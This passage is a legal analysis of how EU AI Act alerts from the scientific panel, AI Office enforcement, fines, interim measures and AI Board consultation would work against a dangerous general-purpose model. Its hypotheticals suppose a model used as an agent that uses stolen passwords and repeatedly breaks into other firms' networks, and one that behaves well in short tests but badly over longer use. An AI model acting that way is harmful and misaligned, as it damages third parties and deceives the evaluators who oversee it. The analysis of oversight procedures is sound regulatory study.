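Article 18 of the European Commission's regulation requires a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members" of the panel. This means a majority of all members, not just those who vote, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes. Abstaining or missing the vote therefore has the same effect as voting against. If a member left and the Commission hadn't yet named a replacement from its reserve list, 30 votes out of 59 would presumably be enough.

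A group of 20 to 30 members can therefore ask for a provider's documents but can't issue an alert about what they contain. The regulation's preamble justifies the higher threshold by the "possible implications" of an alert for a provider. If news of an alert leaked, customers might drop the provider's product and investors might sell their shares, even if the suspicion proved wrong. False alarms would also harm the panel, because the AI Office would learn to discount its warnings. An alert backed by 31 scientists is also difficult to dismiss as the opinion of a few activists.

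However, a majority takes time to assemble. The panel's members specialize in fields as different as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the measurement of computing power. If 25 of them could judge a technical claim about an AI agent's hacking ability, at least six more would have to take their colleagues' word for it or wait to be persuaded. That delay is tolerable when the concern is a trend over months, but it could be serious if a model were already attacking networks.

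The panel's rules of procedure could make it easier or harder to pass an alert. The regulation requires them to cover voting, including by a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel used one for alerts, a member who did not reply would help an alert to pass. It is debatable whether silence from 31 members would amount to the majority decision that Article 18 requires. The panel can also add steps for alerts, such as a short deadline for urgent votes.

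The Commission must publish the panel's rules of procedure, but its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has biographies and declarations of interest but not the rules. The other advisory bodies seem to be further along. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure that month and that the AI Board endorsed new ones. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell how quickly the panel could hold a vote in an emergency.

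A member who can't find 30 colleagues to support an alert can still write to the AI Office, which can open a case on its own initiative. But an informal message doesn't trigger the two-week deadline or the AI Office's duty under Article 90 to inform the Board.

### The AI Office's two weeks

The panel sends an alert through a secure online interface, which the AI Office must provide and which must also let users correct, modify, withdraw and close alerts. The interface needs to be secure because an alert may explain in detail how to make a model do something dangerous. The regulation doesn't specify whether the panel needs a second vote to withdraw an alert or change its substance, so members who disagree about an alert after the vote could also end up disagreeing about the procedure for changing or withdrawing it.

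The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for corrective measures. If it decides to use none of them, it must close the alert.

The Act's preamble gives an alert more weight than Article 90 does. According to the preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which suggests that an investigation should normally result, but Article 90 leaves the response optional. Because the articles take precedence, the panel can make the AI Office consider a danger but can't make it investigate. This limit is reasonable because the panel doesn't answer to voters or to the Parliament, and it doesn't have to defend an investigation in court or pay for one.

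The two weeks begin when the AI Office receives the "complete" alert. Before it decides, the AI Office can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. The natural reading is that a new two-week period then begins. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the AI Office can ask.

Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March. On 14 March, a day before the deadline, the AI Office asks for more test results, and the panel supplies them ten days later. The new deadline is 7 April. If the AI Office asks another question on 6 April and the panel again takes ten days, the deadline moves to 30 April. The AI Office could take 60 days in this way without missing a deadline. Missing one would have little consequence anyway, since the regulation sets no penalty for lateness and doesn't treat silence as acceptance of the alert.

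Some rule about completeness is necessary. Without one, the panel could start the AI Office's deadline with a two-paragraph alert supported only by a newspaper article, and the Office would have to either close a potentially serious alert or investigate a company on almost no evidence. But the AI Office alone decides what is missing. A better rule would allow it one request for information, or require it to make all its requests within the first few days.

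At worst, the AI Office might ask the panel for information that only the provider has, and the panel would then have to apply to the AI Office to obtain it. That application would require a rapporteur, 20 supporters and another two-week period, and the alert would remain incomplete in the meantime. An AI Office that took the alert seriously would avoid this by asking the provider directly, since a request for information is one of the measures it can take in response to an alert.

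The regulation also does not make clear who should answer the AI Office's questions. Article 19 refers to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", but an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The phrase probably came from the article on applications for provider information, which each have a single author. The member who led the drafting would presumably reply, but if that member were ill or travelling, the alert could remain incomplete until somebody else took over.

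The regulation sets a similar two-week procedure for when someone applies for a provider's documents or a national market surveillance authority asks for the panel's help. Of the three kinds of request, an alert needs the most votes, and the AI Office has to explain the least when it turns one down.

| | National authority asks for the panel's help | Panel asks for a provider's documents | Panel sends a qualified alert |
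|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who must agree | None | 20 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Time limit for the AI Office | Two weeks from the complete request | Two weeks from the complete request | Two weeks from the complete alert |
| Can the AI Office ask for more and restart the period? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it give reasons for turning the request down? | Yes, to the authority | Yes, to the panel | No express duty |
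| Must it tell the AI Board? | No express duty | Yes, in regular reports | Before it launches measures, and about the measures taken, but not when it closes the alert |

### Closing an alert

Article 19 of the implementing regulation doesn't require the AI Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert. The interface would presumably show that the alert was closed, but the panel wouldn't necessarily learn whether the AI Office doubted the evidence, thought the risk was too small or lacked the staff to investigate. If the AI Office doubted the evidence, members could look for better evidence. If it lacked the staff, they might do better to raise the matter publicly.

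General Union law may partly fill this gap. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. It's uncertain whether closing an alert counts as such a decision, and whether an advisory panel, rather than a person affected by the decision, could insist on the right. Neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation provides for an appeal against a closure. Nothing in them prevents the panel from sending a second alert with new evidence, but without reasons for the closure, members would have to guess what was wrong with the first.

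The strongest argument against publishing the AI Office's reasons for closing an alert is that an unfounded alert could hurt a provider that has done nothing wrong, and the reasons might contain the provider's secrets. But that doesn't justify withholding the reasons from the panel, whose members have signed declarations of confidentiality and risk dismissal if they break them. The AI Office already has to give the panel reasons when it refuses an application for a provider's documents, which may involve equally sensitive information.

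The AI Board is in a similar position. The AI Office must inform it before launching measures in response to an alert, but not when closing one. National governments therefore learn about the alerts that lead to action, but if an alert is closed, a government could be unaware that 31 scientists had warned of a danger to its citizens. A line about closed alerts in the AI Office's regular report to the Board would add little risk of a leak, even with 27 governments informed, because the report must already cover the panel's applications for information, including those the Office refuses. The panel's chair and vice-chair also attend some Board meetings, as they did in November 2026, and could mention a closed alert there if the confidentiality rules allowed it.

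Whether the public would learn of an alert depends on how one reads Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation. It requires the secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" issued in carrying out its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the Union's strategic interests. This could include alerts, because Article 68(3) lists warning the AI Office under Article 90 among the panel's tasks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out. But one could also argue that an alert is a warning, not an opinion or recommendation. The regulation's article on hearings also mentions Article 68(3) and Article 90 separately, which suggests that they cover different work.

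Even if the publication rule covers alerts, its exceptions are wide enough for the secretariat to withhold most of the text. Keeping an alert confidential while the AI Office investigates would be reasonable, both to protect the provider and to avoid teaching others how to misuse the model. There is less reason to withhold the number of alerts the AI Office has received and closed each year, since this would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether the procedure was in use.

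The closure figures could be misleading, because under Article 19 the AI Office must close an alert unless it launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93. Suppose the panel alerts the AI Office that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission agrees and designates it. The overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists designation as a possible result of an alert, but designation takes place under Article 52. If the AI Office launched no other measure, it would have to close the alert even though the Commission had acted on it.

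### Who sits on the panel

The panel had no members for the first ten months that the rules on AI models applied, so it could not issue a qualified alert before June 2026. Applications were open from June to September 2025. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and for expertise in areas such as model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power.

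The selection rules also require at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of a Member State or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the other countries in the European Economic Area. On a panel of 60, that is at least 48 members. Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members, provided that a suitable candidate applied and the panel as a whole still covers the necessary fields.

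According to the nationalities on the European Commission's list, 49 members come from the EEA, one more than the minimum. Every Member State has at least one. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three, while Liechtenstein has none. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two members each, and the other five come from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

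Months before the appointments, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the quotas would weaken the panel. The regulation needed the Member States' approval, and they used that power to press the Commission for guaranteed seats, Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone who deeply understood the most advanced models. He thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who were close to public administration and far from the technology. He wanted the Commission to use the exception to the quotas when candidates were unsuitable, and to favour independent evaluators and researchers in their twenties and thirties.

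Zenner has a point about the vote. Every member counts towards the 60, whatever they know about a particular danger, so each seat that goes to a generalist makes it harder to find 31 people who can judge a technical alert for themselves. But the quotas are looser than his criticism suggests, because they apply to nationality, not place of work. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* notes that only one of the three Italian members works in Italy. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. A small country's seat can likewise go to one of its nationals at a leading laboratory or university abroad.

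The members from outside the EEA include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, and Adam Gleave, the British head of FAR AI, which studies AI safety. The quotas limited how many members could come from abroad, but these appointments suggest that they didn't shut out people with the experience Zenner wanted. Geographical balance also has advantages. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and may find it easier to trust a body that includes someone who knows their country's institutions. A government is also less likely to dismiss an alert as the work of a few foreign researchers.

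The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Moës is also chief executive of The Future Society, according to El Cronista's *UN*. In November 2026 that organisation co-wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urging European leaders to enforce the AI Act's rules for advanced models in full. A provider named in an alert might cite the letter as evidence of bias. The regulation bars members from working for AI providers but not from belonging to groups that campaign for stricter enforcement. Members must declare their interests publicly, and an alert needs 31 votes, so no member can issue one alone.

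### The panel's dependence on the Commission

The panel warns the Commission, which also controls much of how the panel works. The Commission selects the members and, after receiving the panel's recommendation, formally appoints the chair and vice-chair. Its staff provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses who leads each task. If it appoints a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it can remove that person from a panel task when it thinks the two roles conflict.

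The Act counters this to some extent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members may not seek or take instructions from anyone when carrying out their duties. But the regulation's detailed conditions concern independence from providers, so a member can work closely with the Commission without breaking them. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is one of the 60 members on the Commission's list. If the panel voted on an alert that implied the AI Office had overlooked a danger, he could be judging his own advice. He has only one vote, and his knowledge of what the AI Office is already doing could save the panel from sending a redundant alert. The panel could ask him to abstain, but under the majority rule an abstention would count against the alert.

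The dependence also has practical benefits. The secretariat can arrange meetings, handle secure documents and manage contracts, which 60 people with other jobs would struggle to do. Regular contact with the AI Office lets members learn what evidence it finds persuasive before they draft an alert. A fully separate panel would need its own staff and budget, and it might know less about open cases.

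The regulation restricts the Commission's power to remove members. Under Article 4, the Commission may end the membership of someone who resigns or no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality. Sending an unwelcome alert isn't a ground for removal. The Commission can renew members' terms when they end in June 2028, but the regulation sets no separate criteria for deciding who stays. Members who hope to stay could therefore be reluctant to embarrass the Commission, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

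## What the Commission can do after a warning, and when the AI Board is involved

When the AI Office takes up a warning about a model, the Commission does not have to test the model or wait for the AI Board before telling the provider to withdraw it from the European market. This could take about a week in an emergency, or 15 months if the Commission took every optional step in turn and waited for a Board meeting. The rules fix only a few of those days, so the timing depends mostly on how the Commission chooses to proceed.

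The open letter that The Future Society co-wrote in November 2026 asked the Commission to follow its questions to AI companies with "the full escalation ladder", as Uuk reports. The AI Act lets the Commission skip most of these steps, though a cautious regulator would probably take them one at a time. The table shows the Commission's powers when it opens a case without a qualified alert.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Who decides | The Board's part | Time limits |
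|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before it requests access to a model or asks for measures | AI Office | None | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | Commission | None | Commission sets one for each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When a provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | AI Office must consult it first | Commission sets one for access to the model |
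| Measures up to withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | None | None |
| Interim measures (procedural regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent infringement | Commission | None | None |
| Designation (Article 52) | When a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Commission | None | Two weeks for the provider to notify; none for the Commission |
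| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | Commission | Commission informs it "as appropriate" | At least 21 days for the provider's reply |

After a qualified alert, the AI Office must inform the Board before the Commission uses its enforcement powers. The scientific panel also becomes involved again, because the Commission's regulation on the panel requires the secretariat to consult the panel's chair and appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

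The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began, and covers only AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns a separate draft for AI systems.

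### Questions to the provider

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it asks for access to a model. Under Article 92, the dialogue can cover the provider's own tests, its internal safeguards and what it has done to reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can hold another dialogue before the Commission asks the provider to take measures. Both are optional and have no time limit, so a provider that wants to delay has a reason to keep talking, though the Commission can end the talks at any time.

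The Commission can also settle a case through dialogue with the provider. Suppose a model keeps using stolen passwords when customers run it as an agent, and the provider offers to block it from logging in to outside systems until engineers have retrained it. The Commission can make that commitment binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This may protect people sooner than a contested withdrawal, because the provider's engineers know the model and can start at once. If the provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed.

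A request for information is more formal. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, 27 days after the powers began. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The AI Office didn't need to wait for the next Board meeting, which was 19 days away.

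The procedural regulation sets no minimum time for a provider to answer. The Commission must balance the provider's right to be heard against the need to move quickly, so it could allow three days in an emergency and two months for a routine check. A provider can ask for more time before the deadline if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The period starts on the next working day, so for a request sent on a Friday evening it starts on Monday.

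### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers to a request for information were insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk, without first requesting information. So an AI Office that distrusted a provider's answers could go straight from an alert to testing.

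The second ground for an evaluation covers only models with systemic risk. If the alert concerns a powerful model that nobody has classified, the Commission would first have to either designate it or request information and find the answers insufficient. Either way, the AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates the model. Evaluation is the only power over models for which the Act requires consultation.

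Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. This access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. If the provider could watch the tests, it could learn which weakness the Commission suspected and adjust the model before the evaluators had finished. But security teams use the same logs to notice when someone is stealing model weights. The regulation limits the demand to what is needed for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so the provider may be able to keep some logs running. An evaluator who has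 full access to the model without the logs needs very good security.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft's employee-level access because it would vary from one provider to the next. It also objected that a provider couldn't contest the terms before having to comply. The final regulation kept employee-level access but requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It still has no procedure for contesting the terms beforehand, which burdens providers but removes one possible source of delay.

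Finding evaluators could take longer than getting access. The Commission can hire them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Appointing panel members is probably the quickest option if the Commission has no list ready. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many who do have worked for the companies that make them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications, but the regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them.

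The AI Office is still working out how some evaluations should be done. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a provider for an extended period with access like that of its staff. The workshop's questions include what qualifications evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a provider may delay publication of their findings. Embedded access would help evaluators assess a model that behaves well in short tests but badly over weeks of use. The Commission already has the legal power to demand this access, but the first embedded evaluation would probably be slow because the people involved would have to settle these questions as they went.

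### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

These are called requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

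The milder measures are harder to use against a systemic risk than the severe ones. The Commission can ask a company to comply with certain duties under the Act, but this power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Before the Commission can ask a company to add a safeguard, it must consult the Board and evaluate the model, which may take months of testing. It can ask for the model to be withdrawn from the market without either step, as soon as it thinks this necessary and appropriate.

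In practice the principle of proportionality narrows this gap. A court would ask why the Commission had withdrawn a model if a smaller step would have removed the danger. The Commission could instead restrict the model, for example by asking the provider to offer it in the Union only as a chatbot, unable to act on other computers, until the provider fixed the fault. This would work much like a mitigation measure and wouldn't depend on an evaluation.

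The effect of these measures depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers use it over the internet, the company can cut off European access in hours. If the company has published the weights, withdrawal would stop it from offering new downloads, but existing copies would keep working, and recalling them would be close to impossible.

Article 94 gives the model's provider the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Union's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on Springlex, presents these rights as a safeguard where the AI Act itself doesn't give enough protection. The Commission must give the provider reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for comment before taking it. It can act first if health, safety or another legally protected public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait, but it must then hear the provider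 as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

### Designation as a systemic-risk model

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition for high-impact capabilities. If the Commission discovers a model that the provider should have reported, it can designate the model itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A provider that reports a model may argue that the model shouldn't count as a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed only after six months and with new evidence.

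Designation gives the provider the duties in Article 55 and allows the AI Office to investigate the model's systemic risks without first showing that the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission has no deadline for designating a model and need not consult the Board. Even after an alert, the duty to inform the Board doesn't clearly apply to designation, because Article 90 ties that duty to the enforcement powers in its own section of the Act, and designation is in a different chapter.

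### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses a measure the Commission has requested, or denies it access to a model. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with 20 billion euros in turnover could be fined up to 600 million euros.

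The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow the provider to respond. The final procedural regulation gives the provider at least 21 days, while the March 2026 draft gave at least 14, according to PPC Land. The response is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions under strict conditions. They can't see the internal documents of the Board or the scientific panel, which should make it easier for panel members to write frankly to each other about a model. The Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

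A fine comes too late to stop a fast-moving danger, so its main use after a warning is to make companies take the other powers seriously. The AI Act's fines could be better suited to this. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally build up for each day a company disobeys, but it sets no rate and doesn't expressly empower the Commission to impose them. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Under the AI Act, a company that kept a withdrawn model on sale could calculate the largest possible fine in advance and treat it as a cost, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it continued.

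The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, so the Commission can hold long talks with a provider without losing the power to impose a fine.

### Interim measures

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that might end in a fine. Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural regulation limits these measures to urgent cases, in which waiting could seriously damage health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

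But danger alone isn't enough. If a provider has done everything the Act requires and its model is still dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. This shouldn't matter often for systemic-risk models, because failing to deal properly with a serious risk is likely to infringe Article 55. For other models, the duties mostly concern paperwork, so it would be hard to connect an urgent danger to a missing document.

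The wording also leaves it unclear whether the Commission can order interim measures after it opens proceedings, because Article 5(3) begins with "Before opening proceedings". It would make little sense for the Commission to lose an emergency power just when its case had become stronger, but a provider could rely on the literal text. The Commission can avoid the problem by ordering the measures before it opens proceedings, or by making a request under Article 93 at any stage.

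The Digital Services Act's version of this power, in its Article 70, stands on firmer ground.

| | AI models | Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the power is | Commission's procedural regulation | The Act itself |
| When the Commission can use it | Before it opens proceedings | In proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance |
| Danger required | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Serious damage to users of the service |
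| Evidence required | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
| Duration | Not stated | A fixed period, which the Commission can renew |
| Fine for ignoring the order | Not expressly provided | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The first row could cause the most trouble in court. Parliament and the Council authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but Articles 92 and 101 don't mention interim measures. An implementing regulation may explain how to apply a law but may not add to it, so a provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation already lets an authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases. On that view, Article 5(3) only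 sets out how the Commission would use powers it already had. It would be safer for the Commission to cite Article 93 in any interim order, which would also give it a clear basis for a fine if the provider disobeyed.

The threat of an order is sometimes enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to use the Digital Services Act to suspend the reward programme in TikTok Lite, an app that paid people to watch videos. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. A company with a valuable business in Europe might react the same way to a threat under the AI Act, even if its lawyers thought the legal basis was weak.

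### From an alert to a restriction

Suppose the scientific panel sends a complete alert about a systemic-risk model that companies in all 27 Member States use over the internet. When customers run it as an agent, it repeatedly breaks into other firms' networks. The provider has known about the break-ins for a month and has changed nothing. The AI Office accepts the alert, and the Commission eventually has the model restricted.

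The Commission can act fastest by issuing an interim order based on the panel's evidence and hearing the provider afterwards. The process takes longest if the Commission goes through every optional step one after another.

| Step | Fastest (days) | Slowest (days) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office decides on the alert | 1 | 14 | Law: two weeks at most |
| AI Office informs the Board | 0 | 0 | Law requires it but sets no waiting period |
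| First structured dialogue | 0 | 30 | Assumption; optional |
| Provider answers a request for information | 0 | 42 | Assumption: four weeks plus a two-week extension |
| AI Office studies the answers | 0 | 30 | Assumption |
| AI Office consults the Board on an evaluation | 0 | 105 | Law requires it but sets no period; assumes a wait for the next meeting |
| Commission appoints experts and obtains access | 0 | 60 | Assumption |
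| Experts evaluate the model | 0 | 90 | Assumption |
| Second structured dialogue | 0 | 30 | Assumption; optional |
| Commission prepares its decision | 3 | 30 | Assumption |
| Provider comments | 0 | 14 | Law: at least ten working days unless urgent |
| Provider restricts the model | 2 | 14 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **6** | **459** | |

The fastest path takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 days. The slowest takes 459 days, or about 15 months. Only 28 of those days come from the law, 14 for the AI Office and 14 for the provider. The other 431 are assumptions about how long people would take, and could easily be wrong in either direction. An evaluation, for example, might take three weeks or half a year.

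The total depends as much on whether the steps overlap as on how long each one takes. If the AI Office consulted the Board about an evaluation on the day the Commission sent its request for information, the wait for the Board would overlap with the 72 days spent waiting for the answers and studying them, and the total would fall to 387 days. The Commission could also skip the evaluation. If it wrote to the provider under Article 93 as soon as it had accepted the alert, and gave the company its ten working days to comment, the fastest path would take 20 days instead of six. That may be the most realistic schedule for a serious danger that isn't already causing more damage every hour.

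Neither total includes delays from an incomplete alert, a court challenge or a provider's refusal to comply. A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, but the provider can ask the EU courts to suspend it while the case is pending. If the provider refused to restrict the model, the Commission would need to send preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days before imposing a fine, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

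### What the AI Board does

The national representatives on the Board serve three-year terms, renewable once, according to RGPD's *Article 65 Establishment and structure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board*. The AI Office attends without a vote. The Board may also invite other authorities or experts when a subject concerns them. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and the rules also cover voting on other matters. The Act creates two standing subgroups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities, and the Board can set up other standing or temporary ones.

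The Board's work ranges from coordinating national authorities to advising the Commission on international questions, as Springlex's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* sets out. Article 66 also allows the Board to give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts and to receive Member States' opinions on them. A government that learned of an alert could therefore press the Board for an opinion, which the Commission would have to read but wouldn't have to follow.

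Until late 2026 the Board's chair came from the country that held the presidency of the Council, which changes every six months. On 18 November the Board endorsed new rules under which members elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Under the old rules, a case that followed the slowest path would have outlasted at least two presidencies, and the chair would have changed each time. An elected chair could probably serve for the whole case. The change might also help in an emergency, since a chair who had held the post for a year would know whom to call in the AI Office and the national ministries.

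The Irish presidency ends on 31 December 2026, and the Commission expects the next meeting, in early March 2027, to take place under the new rules. The Commission's announcement leaves open who chairs the Board between those dates. This could affect how quickly the Board meets, because under the Act the AI Office convenes meetings at the chair's request. An outgoing chair could stay on until the election, or a temporary one could step in. It would be better to settle this before a warning arrives.

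### Whether the Board can slow the Commission down

The duty to inform the Board should cause almost no delay. The AI Office can write to the 27 representatives and act the same day, because Article 90 doesn't require it to wait for a reply. But every government then learns that a provider is under suspicion before the Commission has acted. If the provider were Mistral, the French representative would be among the first to know, and the French government might ask the Commission to wait. The Commission would be legally free to resist that political pressure.

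Consultation is slower because the AI Office must give the Board a real chance to respond. The AI Office doesn't need the Board's consent, so it could go ahead with an evaluation even if a majority opposed it. But if it skipped the consultation or allowed only an hour for it, the provider could ask a court to annul the decisions that followed. Representatives also need time to ask colleagues at home, since few will already know whether a particular model has caused trouble in their country.

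Waiting for a scheduled meeting would be much worse. The Board met on 17 September and 18 November 2026, 62 days apart. If the March meeting falls on the 3rd, the winter gap will be 105 days. Meetings also have long agendas. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the September meeting covered recent AI incidents, the Commission's enforcement work, AI literacy, transparency, cybersecurity and the Board's own organisation. In November the members discussed incidents again, between presentations on industrial AI, small businesses and the testing of driverless vehicles. Such agendas leave enough time for an overview, but not for careful questions about one company's model.

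Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to happen at a meeting. The European Artificial Intelligence Board's original rules of procedure refer to the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, which allow a group to give its opinion in writing unless a majority of members asks for a meeting. The Commission didn't mention written consultation when it announced the new rules, so it's unclear whether they allow it. Even if they don't provide for it, emailing all members a clear question with a reasonable deadline would arguably be a consultation in the ordinary sense. A provider that challenged it would have to show that the Board needed to meet.

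If written consultation took a week, the slowest path would take 361 days instead of 459. The Board could reduce the legal risk by agreeing in advance on how long members have to comment on an evaluation proposed after an alert, for example five working days, or two in an emergency. It could also hold an extraordinary meeting by video. A subgroup for models could prepare answers, but the AI Office would be safer consulting the full Board as well, because the Act names the Board, not its subgroups.

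### The case for consulting it

The Board can give the Commission information that testing the model can't reveal. If the model in the example runs the booking systems of half the clinics in Slovenia, a sudden restriction could harm patients there. The Slovenian representative can find out which clinics need time to switch. Another country may have seen the same break-ins and blamed criminals for them. National authorities will also have to deal with the companies whose products stop working, and they can prepare better if they know what the Commission is considering.

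Governments' support also makes a measure harder to fight. A company that may have to withdraw its model is likely to lobby governments in countries where it has offices, data centres or large customers. If those governments' representatives on the AI Board have already seen the evidence and raised their objections, a minister is less likely to be surprised into taking the company's side. The Commission could also cite the consultation in court as a sign that it had considered the effects across the Union.

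These benefits are greatest when the Commission is about to restrict or withdraw a model, because people then lose a service and governments come under pressure. Yet the Act requires consultation only before an evaluation, when the burden falls mainly on the provider and delay does most to hold up the evidence. After an alert, the Commission must inform the Board before withdrawing a model but need not consult it, though it may. In an urgent case, it could restrict the model first and consult the Board during the prompt review that Article 18 requires, when the governments' answers could still change how long the restriction lasts and which services it covers.

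## Where the AI Office's authority ends and national authorities' begins

A warning about a dangerous model may first look like a complaint about a product. A school might report a tutoring app, or a clinic an agent that books appointments, before anyone knows whether the fault lies in the product or in the model it runs on. Where the fault lies helps determine whether the case goes to the Commission or to a national authority. In November 2026, six of the 27 Member States had not chosen a national authority.

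### Why it matters whether the fault is in the model

If a model gives dangerous answers in every product that uses it, its developer can protect all users by correcting the model once. But if a start-up caused the problem by switching off a safety filter, only the start-up needs to act, and restricting the model would punish many companies that did nothing wrong.

The AI Office and the national authorities also see different evidence. A national authority hears about one product at a time, so it may mistake a fault in the underlying model for carelessness by the small firm that built the product. The AI Office may have the developer's risk assessment but know nothing about the product. A simple first test is to send the same request to a second product that runs on the same model. If both products fail, the model is the more likely cause. If only one fails, the model may still be at fault,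 because the other firm may have added a filter that hides the problem.

A company can also move its product from national supervision to the AI Office by changing the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which few start-ups could afford. A company that only lightly retrains a model on its own documents remains a downstream provider under national supervision, even if the retraining weakened the model's safeguards.

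### Article 75 before and after the AI Omnibus

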